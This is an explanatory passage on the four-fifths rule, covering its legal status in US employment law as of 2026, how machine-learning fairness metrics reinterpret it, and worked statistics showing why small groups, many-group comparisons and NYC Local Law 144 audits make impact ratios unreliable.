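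By 2024 the Labor Department's contractor office, whose predecessor wrote the 1974 memo, had also stopped mentioning the rule in its compliance manual. The Guidelines applied to contractors partly through Executive Order 11246, which the government has since rescinded, as the law firm Seyfarth notes.

### The number in machine learning

Computer scientists were adopting the four-fifths rule while courts and agencies were relying on it less. Feldman and colleagues' 2014 definition uses the same 0.8 threshold but omits several of the rule's conditions.

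| | Uniform Guidelines, 1978 | Feldman and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Group with the highest selection rate | Default group, usually the majority |
| Ratio of exactly 0.8 | Not a sign of adverse impact | Disparate impact |
| Low ratio, small numbers | May not be adverse impact | Disparate impact |
| Ratio above 0.8, large numbers | May still be adverse impact | No disparate impact |
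| Consequence of a low ratio | The employer may have to justify the procedure | The data set "has disparate impact" |

The newer version is now so familiar that something close to it appears even in Watkins and Chen's paper, which they wrote to correct misunderstandings of the rule. Their introduction describes the rule as covering a rate "equal to or less than four-fifths of the dominant group", which is closer to the computer scientists' definition than to the 1978 text.

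Watkins and Chen object mainly to calling the ratio "disparate impact". In American law, the term can mean a body of law, the analysis a lawyer carries out under it, or a court's finding that someone has violated it. The four-fifths rule is one optional tool in the first part of that analysis. When researchers use the legal term for the ratio and fairness toolkits offer a function by that name, users can easily think the software has done the whole analysis. Watkins and Chen worry most about companies in regulated fields, where a compliance team might calculate 0.85 and conclude that a model is lawful without choosing a population, testing for significance, examining the business justification or searching for alternatives.

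They also argue that the metric adds a moral judgement that the original rule lacked. Enforcement agencies treated a low ratio as a reason to ask questions, but under the machine learning definition a low ratio is itself the wrong, and a model must score above 0.8 to count as fair.

Even so, there are reasons to want a common threshold. In 1979 the agencies defended the ratio as practical and easy to administer, and argued that people make many everyday decisions without a significance test. A company with hundreds of models needs a way to decide which to examine first, and a fixed, well-known threshold is harder to manipulate than one that each company picks after seeing its own results. Computers have weakened part of the original case, because anyone can now quickly run the statistical test that California's consultants could not. But the agencies' point about statistical power still holds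 for groups of modest size.

This defence works when the threshold is used as a screen, where a wrong answer means somebody takes an extra look, but it is much weaker when the threshold is a target. Raghavan and Kim accept that comparing selection rates can help diagnose a problem after the fact, but they see more danger when developers train or adjust a model to reach a certain ratio. A developer also has information that an outsider examining past decisions usually lacks, and can test the model in more revealing ways.

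The EEOC applied the rule to software in *Title VII and AI* (2023), a non-binding document about adverse impact in hiring tools that use artificial intelligence. According to Raghavan and Kim, the agency repeated that four-fifths is a rule of thumb, that it is not always appropriate to rely on, and that it does not replace a test of statistical significance.

### Four-fifths is not a 20-point allowance

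A minimum ratio of 0.8 allows a group's selection rate to fall below the reference group's by up to a fifth of the reference group's rate. This is easy to misread as a maximum difference of 20 percentage points, but the allowed gap is that large only if the reference group's rate is 100%.

This mistake can make a fairness check useless for selective processes. Suppose an employer hires 15% of male applicants and no female applicants. The ratio is 0, the worst possible, but the difference is 15 points, so the employer would pass a check that allows a difference of up to 20 points. Any process that selects fewer than 20% of every group would pass this check.

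The agencies' wording may have contributed to the confusion. They use rates of 15% for men and 10% for women to illustrate "a difference of more than 20%". These rates are 5 percentage points apart, but the agencies meant that the women's rate is a third lower than the men's. They also denied that the rule means the government tolerates "up to 20% discrimination". Unlawful discrimination is possible at any ratio, and other evidence can prove it.

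### US law in December 2026

The Guidelines are still in effect, but the federal government is trying to remove them. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) that the order led the Justice Department and the EEOC to stop using disparate impact in their own civil rights work.

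On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its disparate impact rules are unconstitutional. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the office argues that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. Its main example is the *Ricci* case, in which New Haven's fire department discarded promotion exam results because white firefighters had done better than others. The office would allow liability only if a disparity strongly suggests intentional discrimination. It would also presume that tests and background checks are job-related, and require people who sue to prove that the specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative exists. Under this reading,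 an employer whose aptitude test had a ratio of 0.5 would no longer have to produce a validity study.

Opponents reply that the office cannot change the law. The National Women's Law Center (2026) notes in a "What You Need to Know" primer that the opinion affects only executive agencies, while courts must still apply the statute Congress passed in 1991. It adds that a statistical disparity has never been enough for liability, because employers can justify their practices. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* for applying the law to software. She writes that automated screening can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain, and that under disparate impact law the question is whether the screen measures what the job requires. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) tells employers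 in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* that they can still be liable, but it expects defendants to use the office's arguments in future cases.

The EEOC's regulatory agenda for the year includes a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, according to the National Law Review. In October 2026 the commission sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes its subject as decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring, which fits the Uniform Guidelines. Sending the proposal for review does not rescind anything. A completed rescission would remove the official source of the 0.8 threshold but leave the statute and the court decisions in place.

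The Supreme Court has taken a case about how to measure disparate impact, *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026). A group of parents says that a Maryland school district designed its admissions policy for selective middle schools to reduce the number of Asian American students. The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students made up at least as large a share of those admitted as of applicants. The parents claim intentional discrimination under the Constitution, so Title VII is not directly at issue, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* says the case could still affect employment cases.

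Comparing a group's share of admissions with its share of applicants amounts to dividing its selection rate by the overall rate. Suppose a group makes up 30% of applicants, and a new policy cuts its share of admissions from 45% to 36%. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.2 but stays above 1, so by this measure the group has suffered no disparate impact. According to ABC News's *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026), the parents argue that this benchmark would let a government set racial targets, meet them and avoid any inquiry into its motives. The school district calls its policy a "colorblind lottery". The justices will decide whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show a disparate impact relative to the group's share of applicants. They will rule after January 19, 2027, when the school board's brief is due.

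## Why a small group makes the ratio unreliable

The Uniform Guidelines make an exception for small numbers but don't define "small". Whether a group is too small for a reliable ratio depends mostly on how many of its members would normally get the favourable decision and on whether its rate is the numerator or the denominator, not on headcount alone.

Suppose an employer makes job offers to 30% of a reference group so large that chance barely affects its rate. The other group has 10 members.

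### One person can decide the result

With 10 members, the small group's selection rate can only be 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Dividing by 30% gives a ratio that moves in steps of a third:

| Offers among the 10 | Ratio | Chance if the group's underlying rate is 30% | Chance if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 12.1% | 26.8% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 23.3% | 30.2% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 26.7% | 20.1% |
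| 4 | 1.33 | 20.0% | 8.8% |
| 5 or more | 1.67 or more | 15.0% | 3.3% |

If the group receives two offers, the ratio is 0.67, well below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. One more offer raises it to 1, which means equal selection rates, and no ratio in between is possible.

Each additional offer to a group raises its ratio by 1/(nq), where n is the number of people in the group and q is the reference group's selection rate. The product nq is the number of offers the group would get at the reference group's rate. For 10 people and a rate of 30%, nq is 3, so each offer moves the ratio by 1/3. For 100 people and a rate of 2%, nq is 2, so each offer moves the ratio by 1/2. One offer can therefore move the ratio more for a group of 100 in a very selective process than for a group of 10 in a less selective one.

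Adding people to a small group doesn't always make the ratio more reliable. If the comparison group's rate is 30%, three offers among 12 people give a rate of 25% and a ratio of 0.83, which passes, but three offers among 13 people give a rate of 23% and a ratio of 0.77, which fails. If the underlying rates are equal, the chance of a ratio below 0.8 is 25% for a group of 12 and 42% for a group of 13.

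When the number of places is fixed, sometimes no outcome can pass, as with the four hires in the agencies' example. If 10 men and 10 women apply for 5 places, the most even split gives a ratio of 0.67, and with 7 places it gives 0.75.

Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, call this unevenness "jaggedness". They study 21 measures computed from the four-cell table of outcomes. There are only 286 ways to distribute 10 people among the four cells, compared with 176,851 for 100 people, so a measure can take fewer values when the group is small. The most jagged measures were those that simply divide a count by the size of the group, such as the selection rate.

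Briscoe and colleagues call the problem "sample-size-induced bias", which can be confusing. In statistics, an estimate is biased if its average over many samples differs from the underlying value. They note that they use the term differently, to mean the way some sample sizes shift a measure away from its value in the whole population. The selection rate is not biased in the usual sense. If the underlying rate is 30%, many samples of 10 people will average 3 offers, even though any one sample may have 1 or 5.

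### How far chance moves the ratio

In the table above, the number of offers lands on the value closest to the expected one only about a quarter of the time. If it always did, the coarse steps would matter less. A formula for the typical error shows what causes the gap the rest of the time.

The derivation is easier with the natural logarithm of the ratio R, because a logarithm turns division into subtraction:

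ln R = ln(small group's measured rate) − ln(reference group's measured rate)

A small error in a rate changes its logarithm by about the error divided by the rate. If the underlying rate is 30% and the measured rate is 33%, the error is a tenth of the rate, and the logarithm changes by about 0.1. The variance of a measured rate, which is the square of its standard error, is p(1 − p)/n. Dividing the error by p divides the variance by p², which leaves (1 − p)/(np). When the two groups' errors are independent, their variances add, even though the logarithms are subtracted. With subscript 1 for the small group and 2 for the reference group, this gives

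Var(ln R) ≈ (1 − p₁)/(n₁p₁) + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂)

The square root of this variance is the standard error of ln R, and e raised to that power is the factor by which the ratio is typically off.

If one group has 10 people, the other has 1,000, and the true rate is 30% in both, the small group contributes 0.233 to the variance of the log ratio and the large group 0.002. The small group therefore accounts for 99% of the variance. The standard error of the log ratio is 0.49, a factor of about 1.6 in either direction, so a measured ratio of 0.6 or 1.6 would be unremarkable even though the true ratio is 1. Enlarging the reference group from 1,000 to a million people reduces the standard error only to 0.48. Adding 90 people to the small group instead reduces it to 0.16, a factor of 1.17.

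An audit of 50,000 applicants can therefore still give a very imprecise ratio for a group that contributed only 30 of them.

The ratio is also less reliable when offers are rare. Each term in the formula equals 1/(np) − 1/n, where np is the expected number of offers, so when offers are rare the error depends almost entirely on how many there are. With 100 people in the small group and a very large reference group, the typical error is a factor of 1.03 at a selection rate of 90%, 1.17 at 30%, 1.35 at 10% and 2.0 at 2%. At a rate of 2%, it takes 2,100 people to get the same precision as 100 people at 30%. Very selective processes also tend to have lower ratios for a given difference in scores.

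Auditors who can choose whom to test can reduce this error by adjusting the group sizes. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (2023) derives the same kind of sum for gaps between groups and shows that the best allocation sizes each group in proportion to the spread of its measurements. If the spreads are equal, the groups should be the same size. For an audit of 200 people with rates of 30% in both groups, sampling 24 from a minority and 176 from the majority gives a standard error of 0.33 for ln R, while sampling 100 from each gives 0.22. If the rates differ, the group with the lower rate needs more people. With rates of 20% and 30%, the best share for the first group is about 57%. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* reports a similar rule of thumb from earlier work on intervals for ratios. Employers reviewing last year's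 hires can't choose the group sizes, which depend on who applied.

The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the expected number of offers falls. It treats ln R as a smooth bell curve, but ln R actually moves in steps and is undefined when R is zero. When the underlying rates are equal, the formula gives a 7.2% chance of a ratio below 0.8 for a group of 100 people, close to the exact 7.6%. For a group of 10, it gives 32%, while the exact figure is 38%. Confidence intervals for the ratio are usually based on this formula, so they have the same problem.

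### False alarms and missed disparities

For small groups, calculating the exact probability of each outcome is safer. In the table of 10 people, the ratio is below 0.8 if the group gets two offers or fewer. If the group's underlying rate is 30%, like the reference group's, the chances of 0, 1 and 2 offers add up to 38%, which is the false alarm rate. If the underlying rate is 20%, the true ratio is 0.67, but the group still gets three or more offers 32% of the time, so the check misses a real disparity.

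The same calculation for larger groups, again with a very large reference group at 30%, gives:

| People in the group | Offers needed to reach 0.8 | False alarm (true ratio 1) | Missed disparity (true ratio 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 38.3% | 32.2% |
| 20 | 5 | 23.8% | 37.0% |
| 30 | 8 | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| 50 | 12 | 13.9% | 28.9% |
| 100 | 24 | 7.6% | 18.9% |
| 200 | 48 | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 500 | 120 | 0.1% | 1.6% |

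False alarms decline quickly once a group has more than 50 people. Below that, their frequency zigzags somewhat because a small group's rate can change only in coarse steps. Missed disparities decline more slowly because a group needs a rate of 24% to pass, and an underlying rate of 20% is only 4 points from that threshold, while 30% is 6 points away. Disparities are even harder to detect when the true ratio is closer to 0.8. With a true ratio of 0.75, a group of 500 would pass about 23% of the time.

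With 10 people, a failing ratio is very weak evidence of a real disparity. It happens 38% of the time when the rates are equal and 68% of the time when the true ratio is 0.67, so it is only 1.8 times as likely in the second case. With 100 people, a failing ratio is about 11 times as likely when the true ratio is 0.67 as when the rates are equal.

In groups this small, even the choice of whether a ratio of exactly 0.8 counts as disparate impact matters. Twelve offers among 50 people gives that ratio. The agencies would let it pass, but it counts as disparate impact under Feldman and colleagues' first definition, which raises the false alarm rate for 50 people from 14% to 22%.

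The table also understates how often the four-fifths rule gives a false alarm, because it assumes a fixed reference rate and tests only one group, chosen in advance. The Guidelines compare the lower rate with the higher one, whichever group has the lower rate. Suppose both groups have 10 members and everyone has a 30% chance of an offer. The first group's rate falls below 0.8 of the second's about 38% of the time, and the reverse happens just as often, so the rule finds adverse impact against one group or the other about 76% of the time. Raghavan and Kim's smaller hypothetical firm, where one different hire would reverse the result, is about this size. With more than two groups, there are more chances of a false alarm.

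By chance, a small sample can show a disparity against the wrong group. A group of 10 with an underlying rate of 20% will have a higher measured rate than the 30% reference group about 12% of the time. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, found such reversals when it reduced the size of audit samples, mainly for models with little disparity to begin with. When samples were reduced by 70%, an average of only 68% of the measured values fell within the full sample's 95% confidence interval. Severely biased models rarely looked biased in the wrong direction, but the measured size of the disparity could still be far off.

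Statisticians pointed out these problems almost as soon as the agencies adopted the rule. Greenberg (1979), in *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated both kinds of error for two and three groups. He concluded that the rule would miss many cases of discrimination and often condemn practices that were not discriminatory. Boardman (1979), in *Another Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, calculated exact error probabilities for a case where the employer decides in advance how many people to select.

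An exam with a pass mark can pass any number of people, so one group's results don't affect the other's. If the number of places is fixed, each offer to one group leaves one fewer for the other. In the example of two groups of 10, fixing the number of places at 6 lowers the chance of a false alarm against either group from 76% to 63%, because an even split is the most likely result. Fixing it at 5 or 7 raises the chance to 100%. An analyst who wants exact figures has to know whether the number of places is fixed.

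The best-known simulation is in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006). It modeled hiring processes with two stages, such as a test followed by an interview. Majority and minority applicants had identical distributions of scores, so any violation of the four-fifths rule was a false alarm. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from the minority, and selection rates of 30% or 10%, false alarms occurred 10% to 35% of the time.

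An exact calculation for a single stage gives figures in the same range. If the minority group makes up 12% of 200 applicants, it has 24 people. A group of that size has a 23% chance of a false alarm against a fixed reference rate of 30%, and a 29% chance against a rate of 10%. At a 10% selection rate, it can expect between two and three offers. A second stage makes the ratio even less reliable because fewer people reach it. If 30% pass the first test, about 7 of the 24 minority applicants reach the interview, and a ratio for the interview alone depends on those 7.

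Roth and colleagues then repeated the simulation with realistic differences in average scores between groups. A process that used a cognitive ability test followed by a structured interview failed the four-fifths rule about 75% of the time. Chance can't explain most of these failures, because the simulated groups differed in average score. But an employer can't tell from a ratio below 0.8 alone whether the cause is chance, a difference in scores, an unfair procedure or some mixture. Adding a significance test removed many of the false alarms in the first simulation and somewhat reduced the failures in the second.

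### A small reference group raises the average ratio

So far the small group has been in the numerator. In that position, the ratio is noisy but right on average, at least when the reference rate barely varies. With 10 people and equal rates, the probability-weighted average of the possible ratios in the first table is exactly 1.

When the small group is in the denominator, chance errors in its rate don't cancel out in the ratio. Suppose the reference group has 10 members, the other group is very large, and both have an underlying offer rate of 30%. Three offers in the reference group give a ratio of 1, two give 1.5, and four give 0.75. One offer too few raises the ratio by 0.5, but one too many lowers it by only 0.25.

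To see how large the effect is, write the measured reference rate as p₂(1 + e), where e is the relative error. It averages zero and has variance (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂), the same term as in the formula for ln R. The ratio then contains the factor 1/(1 + e), which is approximately 1 − e + e² for small errors. Averaging over many samples removes e and leaves the variance:

average measured ratio ≈ true ratio × (1 + (1 − p₂)/(n₂p₂))

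At a reference rate of 30%, this formula predicts that the average will be too high by 23% for 10 people, 12% for 20, 5% for 50 and 2% for 100. Exact calculations, which leave out samples where nobody in the reference group gets an offer, give 25% for 10 people and 17% for 20, and match the formula after rounding for 50 and 100.

Upward bias makes the other group look better off than it is. With 10 people in the reference group, a true ratio of 0.67 averages 0.83, which is above the 0.8 line. A few extreme values raise this average, so it doesn't show that most samples pass. When the two underlying rates are equal, about 12% of samples have only one offer in the reference group, which gives a ratio of 3 and pulls the average up. In another 35% of samples, the reference group gets four or more offers and the ratio falls below 0.8, which is a false alarm.

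For most analyses, this bias is a smaller problem than random error. With 50 people in the reference group, the ratio is about 5% too high on average, while the typical error in a single sample is about 24%. Bias matters more when someone averages the ratio over many small samples, such as monthly reports or company branches, because averaging reduces random error but not bias. Computing one ratio from the combined counts avoids most of the bias, as long as the months or branches are similar enough to pool.

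The ratio can be unstable when the reference group is small. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) describes a language model trained to predict which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case concerns. The study sorted 1,000 test documents by whether they contained gendered words, and the 69 that did not became the reference group. The ratio of positive predictions was 2.44 for the original model and 3.56 for a version trained to rely less on stereotypes. Across five training runs of the second version, the ratio had a standard deviation of 0.73.

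For ethnicity, the numerator was the small group, with 136 documents, and the denominator was the reference group, with 864. The ratios were 1.54 (standard deviation 0.10) and 1.48 (standard deviation 0.08). El Kacemi and colleagues drew no conclusions from the gender ratio and relied on other measures.

The reported spread covers only part of the uncertainty because all five runs used the same test documents. It reflects changes in the model between runs, but not the sampling error from using a particular set of 69 documents. The bias could also be large. If the model predicts an article for 5% of the reference documents, or three or four of them, the formula implies that the average ratio is about 28% too high.

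### Zeros and missing values

If each person has a probability p of getting an offer, the chance that nobody in a group of n gets one is (1 − p)ⁿ. In a group of 10, that chance is 3% when the selection rate is 30% and 35% when the rate is 10%. In a group of 100 with a selection rate of 2%, it is 13%.

If no one in the numerator group is selected, the ratio is 0, the worst possible score. This can look like total exclusion even when everyone has the same chance. In a process that selects one in ten people, a group of 10 will have no one selected about one time in three. For a 95% chance that at least one member is selected, the group needs 29 people at a selection rate of 10%, and 149 people at 2%.

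If no one in the reference group is selected, the ratio is undefined, and every simple fix has a drawback. Leaving out the undefined results distorts any average of the rest, because the omitted samples are the ones in which the reference group did worst. Adding a tiny number to each count avoids the division by zero but can produce a ratio in the billions. Adding 1 to each of the four cells in a group's table of outcomes, two of which count selected people, avoids such extreme ratios but pulls every selection rate towards 50%. One offer among 10 people becomes 3 out of 14, which raises the rate from 10% to 21%. Briscoe and colleagues found that adding 1 gave inconsistent results and was sometimes worse than doing nothing.

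Some measures are undefined more often than others. The selection rate has a value whenever the group has members, so the disparate impact ratio is undefined only when the selection rate in its denominator is zero. The true positive rate is undefined for a group if nobody in it has a positive true outcome, which is the case for 11 of the 286 possible tables for 10 people. A ratio of two true positive rates is undefined if either rate is undefined or if the rate in the denominator is zero.

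### Borrowing information from the other group

Briscoe and colleagues propose a correction called cross-prior smoothing. It mixes the small group's counts with those of imaginary extra people whose outcomes follow the pattern in everyone else's data. For the selection rate, it amounts to

smoothed rate = (offers + λ × everyone else's rate) / (n + λ)

where λ is the number of imaginary people. They suggest values from 5 to 20, and at least 100 real people in the group that supplies the pattern. As n grows, the real data outweigh the imaginary people.

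To test smoothing, they took groups from two data sets that fairness researchers often use and drew a million small samples at each size from 5 to 150 people. They then compared each measure's value in the sample with its value in the full group. Smoothing reduced the average squared error for all 15 measures. It helps because a few observations are unreliable on their own, and combining them with information about what is typical makes the estimate more accurate on average.

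Smoothing is useful for estimating one group's rate, but it is less helpful for comparing groups because it assumes that the small group resembles the people it is being compared with. This pulls the ratio towards 1. For example, if 2 of 10 people in the small group receive offers, compared with 30% of everyone else, the ratio is 0.67. Smoothing with λ = 10 adds 10 hypothetical people with a 30% offer rate to the small group. Its rate rises to 5/20, or 25%, and the ratio rises to 0.83, which passes the usual threshold of 0.8.

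In that set-up, smoothing lowers the chance of a false alarm from 38% to 15% but raises the chance of missing a true ratio of 0.67 from 32% to 62%. With the cut-off fixed at 0.8, smoothing mostly exchanges one error for the other. Briscoe and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces variance but adds some bias towards the other group's pattern.

One of their examples uses data from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, to test what to assume about Black defendants when hardly any data on them are available. The pattern for all other defendants is a much better guess than no assumption or an even split among the four cells. But in their table, 14% of Black defendants and 11% of the others have a positive prediction, a ratio of 1.27. Assuming that Black defendants follow the same pattern as the others makes the ratio exactly 1, so a guess that is close for each cell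 still removes the disparity an auditor would be looking for.

### Few people in the training data

All these errors are measurement errors: the ratio is wrong because the test data include too few members of a group. Having too few members in the training data changes the model itself, so the ratio would be different even if it were measured perfectly.

*On the Origins of Sampling Bias* (Zhioua, Binkyte and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect by training models on samples of different sizes and testing them on data sets the size of the full population. One experiment used income data altered so that 90% of men and 10% of women had the positive outcome. For most measures, models trained on less data showed a smaller gap between men and women, because they hadn't seen enough examples to learn to rely on sex. They relied on it more as the training data grew. In the most unequal data, a small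 training set changed the measured gap by as much as 0.38. When men and women had equal rates of positive outcomes, the effect almost disappeared.

They then kept the training set at 1,000 people and varied the proportion of women. Having almost no women reduced the gap when the data were very unequal but increased it when the data were roughly fair. So underrepresentation doesn't consistently make a model look worse or better.

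Zhioua and colleagues say that small training sets "underestimate" discrimination. This is an underestimate only relative to the gap that a model trained on more data would have. If a company deploys the model it trained on 200 people, the smaller gap is real. A company that retrains on a larger data set may therefore see its fairness figures get worse without any error in either measurement. Zhioua and colleagues' main results concern error rates, so they don't directly establish what happens to the disparate impact ratio. Their explanation probably applies to the ratio too, since a model that ignores sex will tend to select men and women at more similar rates.

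Testing a model on more women makes the measured ratio more precise, but training it on more women can make its outcomes less equal if the new records contain the same inequality as the old ones. In an experiment with Dutch census data, Zhioua and colleagues trained models on 100 men and between 2 and 100 women. The gap grew as they added women at random and shrank when they added only women with positive outcomes. Selecting records this way may be reasonable for training, but doing the same with test data would make the measured ratio meaningless.

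Some experiments combine the two effects. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) examines a model that predicts people's occupations and finds that its fairness measures vary more when the training set is smaller. For surgeons, the gap between men and women changed direction between samples. But the model also predicted fewer surgeons in the test data, falling from 903 with the largest samples to 41 with the smallest, so some of the variation must come from measurement. The study recommends the plain difference in selection rates for small data sets because it varied least. That advice doesn't extend to the ratio, which is unstable when both rates are close to zero.

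*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) argues that researchers have paid more attention to small groups in training data than in test data, and that representation in the test data matters at least as much. In its case study of young people's reoffending, uncertainty for the small groups was often too high to call the model fair or unfair, even after the smallest groups had been left out.

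Using some of a small group's data for training leaves less for testing. A developer with data on 100 members of a group might use 70 for training and keep 30 for testing. At a selection rate of 30%, the chance of a false alarm is 7.6% when testing on all 100 and 28% when testing on the 30.

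## Comparing many groups at once, and rules that leave small groups out

The false alarm rates so far mostly apply to comparing one group, chosen in advance, with one reference group. Audits usually cover more groups, and readers look first at the lowest ratio. Suppose seven groups of 50 people all have an underlying selection rate of 30%, and an auditor compares each with a fixed benchmark of 30%. Each group has a 14% chance of a ratio below 0.8. The chance that all seven pass is 0.86 to the seventh power, or 35%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 65%.

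That calculation understates the chance of a ratio below 0.8, because it assumes a fixed benchmark, which auditors rarely have. If they divide by the highest measured rate, as the Uniform Guidelines specify, they divide by a rate that is high partly by chance. An exact calculation for the same seven groups then gives about a 99% chance that at least one ratio falls below 0.8.

Dividing the smallest rate by the largest has the same problem. This method compares the group with the unluckiest result to the group with the luckiest, so random errors don't cancel out over many samples as they normally would. The table shows the approximate ratios when every group has the same underlying rate of 30%. Each figure is the expected lowest rate divided by the expected highest, using a bell-curve approximation.

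| Number of groups | 50 people in each | 500 people in each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 14 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

An audit of 7,000 people in 14 groups of 500 typically gives a disparate impact ratio just under 0.8, even when there is no disparity.

### A lucky small group can set the benchmark

Unequal group sizes add another difficulty, because a small group can become the benchmark by chance. Suppose six groups have thousands of members each and the seventh has 10, all with an underlying rate of 30%. The large groups will have measured rates very close to 30%. The group of 10 has a 35% chance of four or more selections, as in the earlier example of a small reference group. When that happens, it becomes the benchmark, the ratio of every large group drops to about 0.75 or lower, and the process looks unfair to all six.

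### Correcting the spread

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarising differences among many groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates and the ratio of the two. In simulations that divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 groups, all six exaggerated the true differences, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A model can therefore appear to treat people more unequally by language than by age only because the data contain 40 languages and 15 age bands.

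Their correction uses the variance of the groups' rates, because the size of its bias is known:

expected variance of measured rates = variance of underlying rates + average sampling variance

The seven groups of 50 all have the same underlying rate, so their underlying variance is zero. The sampling variance is 0.3 × 0.7 / 50, or 0.0042, which alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates leaves about zero on average.

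Putting an interval around the corrected figure requires a second correction. A common method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed data and recalculates the figure for each. Each redraw adds sampling error to the error already in the data, so Lum and colleagues subtract both. They tested this on simulated data with 100 groups averaging 50 people and no real differences between them. Across 1,000 runs, the 95% intervals from the uncorrected and once-corrected methods never contained the true value of zero, while the "double-corrected" intervals contained it more than 99% of the time.

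They also applied the method to a model that predicts whether people in US census data earn more than $50,000. The ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates across racial groups and across age groups, but the double-corrected intervals included zero for both. The oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people.

The correction produces a variance, which can't be compared with the 0.8 threshold and doesn't show which group does worst. It also estimates each group's sampling variance from that group's own rate. This estimate is too low by a tenth on average for a group of 10, and it is always zero for a group of one.

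Research since then has mostly focused on testing groups one at a time. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, the doctoral thesis that includes the work on size-adaptive tests, Ferrara (2026) argues that standard metrics often flag intersectional groups because of what is essentially noise, while missing real disparities in larger groups. But the uncorrected ratio is still in use. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) divides the lowest selection rate by the highest in an analysis of résumé screening by language models. Its bootstrap interval for how often harm occurs is narrow, from 54% to 57% of screening scenarios, but a narrow interval can't rule out the upward bias that Lum and colleagues describe. That bias may be small if the samples are large.

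### Correcting the number of alarms

One older remedy for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on résumés with names that suggest a Black or a white applicant. With 14 tests, the correction lowers the threshold from 5% to 0.36%. Two models favoured Black-coded names by about 0.4 percentage points, and both results were significant before the correction but not after it.

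The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm, which makes it strict when there are hundreds of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results an analyst flags. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* used it on data from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends applicants based on how they play online games. The study counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

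| Group | Positions examined | Adverse impact | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The correction reduces the number of flagged positions from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants and from 136 to 82 for Black applicants. The remaining 82 are far too many to attribute to the number of tests. Without the correction, the two groups' problems would look more alike than they probably are.

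### New York City's rule

New York City's Local Law 144 requires this kind of many-group table. It bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the impact ratio in two ways. If the tool selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates each category's "scoring rate", which is the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample, and divides it by the highest category's scoring rate.

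The scoring version has a statistical advantage because about half of all applicants score above the median, so the rates are rarely close to zero. But few employers advance half their applicants, and the ratio can fall steeply as the cut-off rises. An audit at the median can therefore make a selective process look much more equal than it is.

Auditors must calculate separate ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined. The city's examples have 2, 7 and 14 categories, so a full audit contains 23 ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the rule does not require a significance test or a confidence interval.

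Under the current text of *The Rules of the City of New York*, an auditor may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it represents less than 2% of the data. The published summary must justify the omission and give the category's number of applicants and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can calculate the missing ratio if the auditor follows the rule.

The city's first worked example has 2,571 applicants in the combined categories. The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American women, giving them the lowest ratio, 0.789. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. If every applicant had the overall 47.5% chance of selection, a group of 17 would have 7 or fewer selections about 39% of the time. These 17 women are under 2% of the data, so the rule lets the auditor leave them out. The lowest remaining ratio would then be 0.806, for Black men, and no ratio would be below 0.8.

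The second example has only 168 applicants, and 10 of its 14 combined ratios are below 0.8. One category, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, has four members. Three of them scored above the median, a rate of 75%, which ties for the highest of any category. If the fourth had too, the benchmark would have been 100%, and every other category's ratio would have been a quarter lower. The auditor can't leave these four men out, because they are 2.4% of the data.

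### Why a percentage is the wrong yardstick

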